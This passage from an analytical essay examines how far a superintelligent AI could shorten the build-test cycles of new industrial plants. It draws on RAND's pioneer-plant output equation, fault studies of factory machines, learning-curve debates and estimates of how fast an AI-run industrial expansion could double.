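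The premise is better supported for output. In RAND's sample, new steps and unfamiliar heat and mass balances were associated with low production, and low bidding cannot explain that.

But some lost output comes from bad workmanship that better drawings would not have prevented, such as the defective gasifier lining at Kemper. An AI might prevent such defects by supervising the work, which would take cameras and constant attention but no new science. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI systems to direct human workers through phones with cameras and microphones before robots replace those workers.

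### Five kinds of surprise

The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody could have worked out the behaviour in advance. That premise is hard to judge as a whole, because engineers call very different things a surprise.

| Kind of surprise | Earlier case | What the designers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known but overlooked | Damp stover moving slowly through conveyors at cellulosic ethanol plants | Wider reading and a cheap test |
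| Computable from known laws | Kemper's undersized nitrogen plant | A careful flow balance |
| Governed by known laws but too costly to compute | Gas bypassing in deep fluidized beds | A better approximation, or a large test bed |
| Dependent on unmeasured inputs | Stresses in a weld that workers had repaired twice at a French reactor | Records or measurements of that weld |
| Needing elapsed time | Hydrogen attack at Anacortes | Years of service, or a faster test that causes the same damage |

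A superintelligence should catch nearly all the overlooked and computable faults, because it would read everything and its attention would not lapse partway through a flow balance.

Gas bypassing is harder. The laws that govern the grains and the gas are more than a century old, but a bed 0.9 metres wide holds nearly two trillion 70-micrometre grains per metre of depth if the grains fill half the space. Engineers have to average over the grains, and none of the models in the 2011 test predicted the bypassing. Finding a better way to average is a thinking task, so a superintelligence might well move some faults out of this category.

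Reasoning alone cannot reveal the stress in a particular weld, so someone has to measure it. But measuring a weld costs far less than building a plant, so the solution is more often better instruments than another build-test cycle. Only faults that take time to develop strictly require waiting, and even then a thicker wall or a better steel may remove the need to find out whether they would occur.

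Real cases do not always fit one category. A good enough calculation could have shown that ritonavir's Form II existed, but when it first crystallized depended on chance. Bosch's tubes are hard to classify for a different reason. In 1910 nobody had a theory to predict what hot hydrogen does to steel, so the only way to find out was by experiment, which could be done in a laboratory without building an ammonia plant.

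### Faults in two factory machines

In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two machines that a computer maker had developed for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. After the machines went into service, users encountered 27 faults that were serious enough to repair and that engineers had diagnosed by the time of the study. Of these, 22 had surprised both designers and users.

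In 10 of the 22 cases, the designers already had the information they needed. For example, they knew that the factory's boards carried small mounds of solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have brought the laboratory under costly rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the legs of some components landed on the sides of the mounds and slid off. In 5 other cases, people in the factory had the information and nobody asked for it. One machine's camera failed on light yellow boards. The factory had supplied only green samples, and the designers had assumed all boards were green.

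The other 7 faults came from changes people made after installation. In one case, engineers thinned a plastic film on the boards to solve an unrelated problem, and the inspection machine's laser began to pick up metal layers underneath.

So the information that could have prevented the fault existed beforehand in 15 of 22 cases, or 68 per cent. Von Hippel and Tyre do not conclude that the designers were careless, because a circuit board has many properties and nobody can tell which ones matter until the design is settled. Colour became relevant only when the engineers chose to use a camera, and yellow became a problem only with the particular camera and lighting they chose. Designers also change their minds as they work, so which facts are relevant keeps changing.

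This explains well why people miss such faults, but it gives much less reason to think a superintelligence would. If a board has 50 properties and a machine has 200, there are 10,000 pairs to check. A team of engineers would never get through them, but an AI could recheck them all after every design change. Faults that involve three or four properties would be harder to find this way, because the number of combinations grows so quickly with each added property.

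Three things suggest that 68 per cent is too high for a pioneer plant. The study counted only faults that engineers had managed to diagnose, which leaves out the most puzzling ones. The people who said the information was easy to provide already knew the answer. And a machine that handles circuit boards involves less unfamiliar physics than a reactor full of hot powder. On the other hand, an AI that ran the whole factory would know about every later change, which might have prevented some of the remaining 7 faults. Kemper's coarse-ash fault is a reason for caution about this, because the plant's own engineers caused it.

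Even a designer with very good foresight faces a substantial chance that the first plant will not work. Suppose a design contains 20 hidden faults, and the designer has the same chance of foreseeing each one, independent of the others.

| Chance of foreseeing each fault | Faults left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 6.4 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

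A designer who removed 19 faults out of 20 would still have to correct the first plant more often than not.

The number of cycles needed to correct faults depends on whether the faults hide one another. The owner can fix five faults in one shutdown if they all appear in the first month, but may need five shutdowns if each fault stops the plant before the next can appear. In the electronics factories, most of the faults that were present from the start appeared within a month of installation, which is encouraging. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that different settings offer different clues to the same problem, so an AI would need good sensors in the plant to diagnose faults quickly.

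### Learning before doing

Engineers can also learn about a process before the factory exists, by experimenting in a laboratory. *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (Pisano, 1996) compared two kinds of drug making. Companies that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments tended to develop the manufacturing process faster when they made drugs by chemical synthesis, but this emphasis did not seem to save time in biotechnology. Pisano attributed this to chemists' deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, which let them learn a lot about the factory from results in a flask. Makers of biotechnology drugs had much less theory to go on.

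The comparison suggests that the need to learn in the factory depends partly on how much people already know, so a superintelligence that knew more might need less of that learning. If it could work out a theory of cell cultures as good as the chemists' theory of reactions, biotechnology would become more like chemistry. But chemists relied on more than a century of experiments and running plants to develop their theory, and a superintelligence would start with a much smaller record in biotechnology than in chemistry.

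In chemistry, small, cheap experiments seem to have replaced expensive ones. This is evidence against the premise that learning takes nearly full-size plants, but it does not show that reasoning can replace experiments. The findings are also correlations from one industry in the 1990s, and biologists have learned a great deal since.

### RAND's equation with better balances

RAND's output equation gives a rough idea of what better prediction might be worth. It put the example solids plant, with three new steps and a quarter of its balances known from earlier plants, at about 35 per cent of design capacity. Suppose an AI could calculate every balance as accurately as a firm could measure it in a running plant. The balances would then contribute 33 points instead of 8.25, with the other terms unchanged:

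85.77 − 29.07 + 33.00 − 12.36 − 17.91 = 59.43

Output rises to about 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, and still a plant that most owners would call a disappointment.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the form of the equation. Merrow and colleagues also fitted a simpler version, without the terms for waste and solids:

output = 60.74 − 9.24 × new steps + 0.51 × balances

In this version, the same change takes the plant from 46 to 84 per cent. The two versions differ because the solids plants were mostly the ones with unknown balances, so data from 43 plants cannot cleanly separate problems caused by solids from those caused by ignorance. Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that theoretical knowledge of solids was much more primitive than that of liquids and gases. If so, part of the 17.91-point penalty for solids reflects ignorance, and a better theorist could recover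 some of it.

Neither figure is a forecast for a superintelligence, because every coefficient comes from plants that people designed. The penalty of 9.69 points for each new step reflects how often people get new steps wrong, and a better designer would presumably get fewer wrong. But the equation might also overstate what an AI would gain from calculating the balances. Firms that knew their balances from earlier plants also had operators who had learned from running those plants, and an AI that only calculated the balances would lack that experience.

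### Trading thought for tests

The most direct reply to the premise about large plants and long runs comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The supplement concedes that even extremely intelligent minds must sometimes wait for results. Its analogy is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 1.2 hours, and after that the time spent in the shop dominates. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that the need for tests would slow an AI much less than people expect, because it could trade thought for tests in several ways:

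- find the answer in observations that people have already made
- find a quicker test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel
- combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterwards
- build equipment that runs the experiments faster
- build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right, and skip the tests

Human engineers have used several of these methods. Rocketdyne set off bombs in the F-1 engine to test for instability more quickly, and Mittasch's laboratory ran thousands of small catalyst tests. Engineers can also choose a vessel's steel for the hottest possible conditions, so that the vessel works whether or not it runs hot.

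The list is therefore realistic, but most of it works only if a quick test produces the same fault as the real plant. NASA's faster ground tests missed the cracking in Orion's heat shield, and running many shallow fluidized beds in parallel will not show the bypassing that occurs only in deep ones.

The supplement's main examples come from easier fields. It cites the Human Genome Project, which used improved methods to map most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. Sequencing DNA is one small operation repeated an enormous number of times, so better machines speed up all of it. The supplement also notes that Einstein's theory of gravity already fitted the orbit of Mercury before astronomers tested it on an eclipse, so waiting for the eclipse caused no delay. But a bale of stover that has spent the winter in a field is much harder to model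 than a planet, which moves through nearly empty space and follows a short equation.

Building for every guess is probably the most useful of these options for process plants, because a builder who cares about speed can pay for spare pumps, thicker walls and large storage tanks between steps. It fails when the true cause is not among the guesses, as with the cracked French cooling pipes.

### The limits of computation and data

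Reasoning also uses computation, and for some problems the amount rises very steeply with size, even for a superintelligence. The computation needed to simulate a turbulent liquid down to its smallest eddies grows roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number. Enlarging the 10-litre stirred tank to 10 cubic metres multiplies that number by about 22, so the full simulation needs about 10,000 times as much computation. The growth is even steeper in exact quantum mechanics, where a general description of 300 particles that can each be in two states takes 2^300 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

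However, engineers rarely need an exact solution. Density functional theory gives useful crystal energies with a tiny fraction of the computation an exact solution would take, and physicists developed it through theoretical work. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but it would have to check them. A pioneer plant operates outside the range of conditions in which approximations have been tested, and without exact solutions to compare against, the superintelligence would need new measurements.

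A designer can also often avoid the hard calculation by choosing a problem that is easier to solve. If nobody can predict how gas will bubble through a large bed of powder, an engineer can choose a multi-tubular reactor and test a single tube. Critics who point to the limits of computation tend to assume that the problem is fixed.

Reed (2026) objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that outside programming the available text mostly describes tasks without recording how people carried them out. Learning more from each example does not help if there are no examples. A developer cannot simulate the missing practice either, because it has no way to check the simulation against the real task. On this view, an AI could become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and still be a novice at starting up a chemical plant.

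Plant operation fits this description fairly well. Companies keep their records private, and RAND got its data only under nondisclosure agreements. But Reed's case is strongest for markets, where the missing information is what people will want. The behavior of steel and syngas doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the known laws of physics can be used to simulate at least part of it. Reed also says that the essay makes "bombastic claims", and argues only that a superintelligence would have to learn from use in the real economy, not that it is impossible. An AI could get much of that practice by running existing plants, which is considerably faster than building new ones.

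### The time that thinking cannot remove

*The Problem-Solving Process*, a book chapter on innovation, divides trial and error into four phases: conceiving a solution, building a prototype, running it and analysing the result. Faster thinking shortens conceiving and analysing. RAND's average stage lengths show roughly how much time that could save. They total 90 months, including 25 for research and development and 31 for construction and start-up together. If an AI did everything before construction instantly, the project would still take 31 months, about 2.9 times as fast.

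This overstates how much time the AI would save. Research and development includes building and running physical test units, so not all of it is thinking time. The stages also overlap, since construction usually begins before half the design is complete. Real projects therefore took less than 90 months, and removing the thinking time would save less.

But construction time is not fixed either. Among RAND's plants it ranged from 4 to 53 months, with small plants among the quickest. Merrow and colleagues list the most common causes of delay as late materials, labour shortages, low productivity, bad weather and strikes, and better planning would help with most of those. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and by roughly doubling the number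 of people in manual work. They base these figures mainly on the gaps between average and top workers and firms today, and describe their note as rough. The threefold gain for firms looks optimistic, because top firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't provide.

The table shows how much the total depends on these assumptions. The time for three cycles assumes that each one needs a new plant.

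| Assumption | Months for one cycle | Speed-up over 90 months | Months for three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only construction and start-up take time | 31 | 2.9 | 93 |
| Half of research and development is also physical work, done once | 43.5 | 2.1 | 105.5 |
| As in the first row, with construction twice as fast | 19 | 4.7 | 57 |
| As in the first row, with construction four times and start-up twice as fast | 9.5 | 9.5 | 28.5 |

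An AI that thought instantly but had to build three plants in a row would take 93 months, slightly longer than people took to build one. The number of cycles matters at least as much as the speed of thought. In practice, owners repair a poor plant instead of replacing it, but Merrow and colleagues say that a plant that works badly after a year is very unlikely to improve much without major rebuilding. That can take the four or five years that Hess found typical.

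Building different designs at the same time would save some of these cycles. If each design has a 36 per cent chance of containing no serious fault, as in the example with 95 per cent foresight, three independent designs have a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one good plant on the first attempt. Designs that share a raw material or a mistaken theory would not be independent, so the real chance would be lower.

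### A one-time gain or a steeper curve

Once a new plant works, the speed of an industrial expansion depends on how quickly later plants get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar expect fully automated factories, which build robots and more factories, to double in number about once a year at first. They then ask how much the doubling would speed up as robots get cheaper to make. In the earlier studies they collect, production must double between 1 and 10 times to halve costs in chemicals, and about 3 times to halve them across the whole economy. Halving costs in three doublings corresponds to a learning rate of about 21 per cent.

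These figures describe industries that people run. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that a superintelligence should have a steeper experience curve, because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. Davidson expected a one-time gain instead. If an AI learned ten times as much from each unit as people do, it would jump ahead on the curve and then continue down the same slope.

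The table compares these views for a learning rate of 20 per cent, with costs as a share of what the first unit would cost if people made it.

| | 8th unit | 1,024th unit |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 51% | 11% |
| Ten times as much learning from each unit | 24% | 5% |
| Exponent *b* doubled (a learning rate of 36%) | 26% | 1% |

The choice between the two views changes the cost nearly fivefold by the 1,024th unit, but much less by the 8th. The dispute over slopes therefore matters much more for robots and solar panels than for a new kind of refinery, of which the world may build only a few.

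Davidson objected that a steeper slope would make the AI's learning advantage per unit keep rising as production grew, and saw no reason why it should. With *b* doubled, 1,024 units would teach the AI as much as about a million units would teach people, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. The commenter replied that such ratios appear whenever engineers get right on the first attempt what others could reach only by trial and error. Modern engineers can calculate whether a rope bridge will hold 100 people, for example, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures to find out. Davidson accepted that better ways of organizing development might produce ratios as high as 10,000 to 1, and that the result might look like a steeper curve. Both thought that people might reach a floor that an AI could go below.

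Under McNerney's model of linked components, the two sides may be describing different abilities. Trying more ideas for each unit produced gives a one-time gain without changing the slope, which depends on how many components have to change together. Halving that number doubles *b*. An AI that only tried more ideas would behave as Davidson expects, while one that redesigned the plant so that engineers could improve each part separately would get the steeper curve.

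Chip factories offer a little evidence. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that their learning curves came from deliberate work on yields and costs, and were not a by-product of volume. More engineering effort should then bring more learning from each unit, as both sides assume. The study also finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site and is lost when the process moves. An AI would presumably forget less than people do, but it would still have to deal with a different building and different machines.

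### Using processes that already work

A superintelligence could also avoid much of the problem by building no pioneer plants. If the example solids plant had no new steps and all its balances were known, RAND's equation would give it an output of 88.5 per cent of design capacity, instead of 35 per cent. China's ammonia works, steel mills and power stations already exist, and an AI could copy their designs.

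This matters for the dispute about how soon an AI could do without people. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate of yearly doubling on existing physical technology. Only their final stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost anything, would be a new process. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses doubling times of a week and the limits natural resources might set. The argument from build-test cycles is strongest against nanotechnology, because nobody has built anything like it, and much weaker against the copying of ordinary factories.

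Copying existing designs also takes time. Another commenter on the paper noted that a new mine, using mature methods, typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible plan, then several more years of planning and construction. Davidson replied by asking how much of that time was due to bureaucracy and how much faster the work would go with ten times the money. Factories without people would also need robots that can do nearly everything a maintenance crew does. Those robots would be new products even if the plants were not, and their makers would have to find out how long the hands and joints last.

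Whether any of this takes two years or twenty depends on the technology. In July 2026 Epoch AI called for people to estimate the time for each technology separately, by defining it concretely, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and working out how long they would need. It knew of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks. Epoch AI argues that such estimates don't require modelling a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build something in a few years, smarter ones could too.

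Epoch AI's best historical example is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that had succeeded. Such calculations also tend to leave out the ways a design can fail. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket can reach but does not cover combustion instability, which was still destroying engines in 1962. An estimate for a new industry would need some figures on failures: the number of new process steps, the smallest test that would reproduce their faults, and the time the slowest fault takes to appear.
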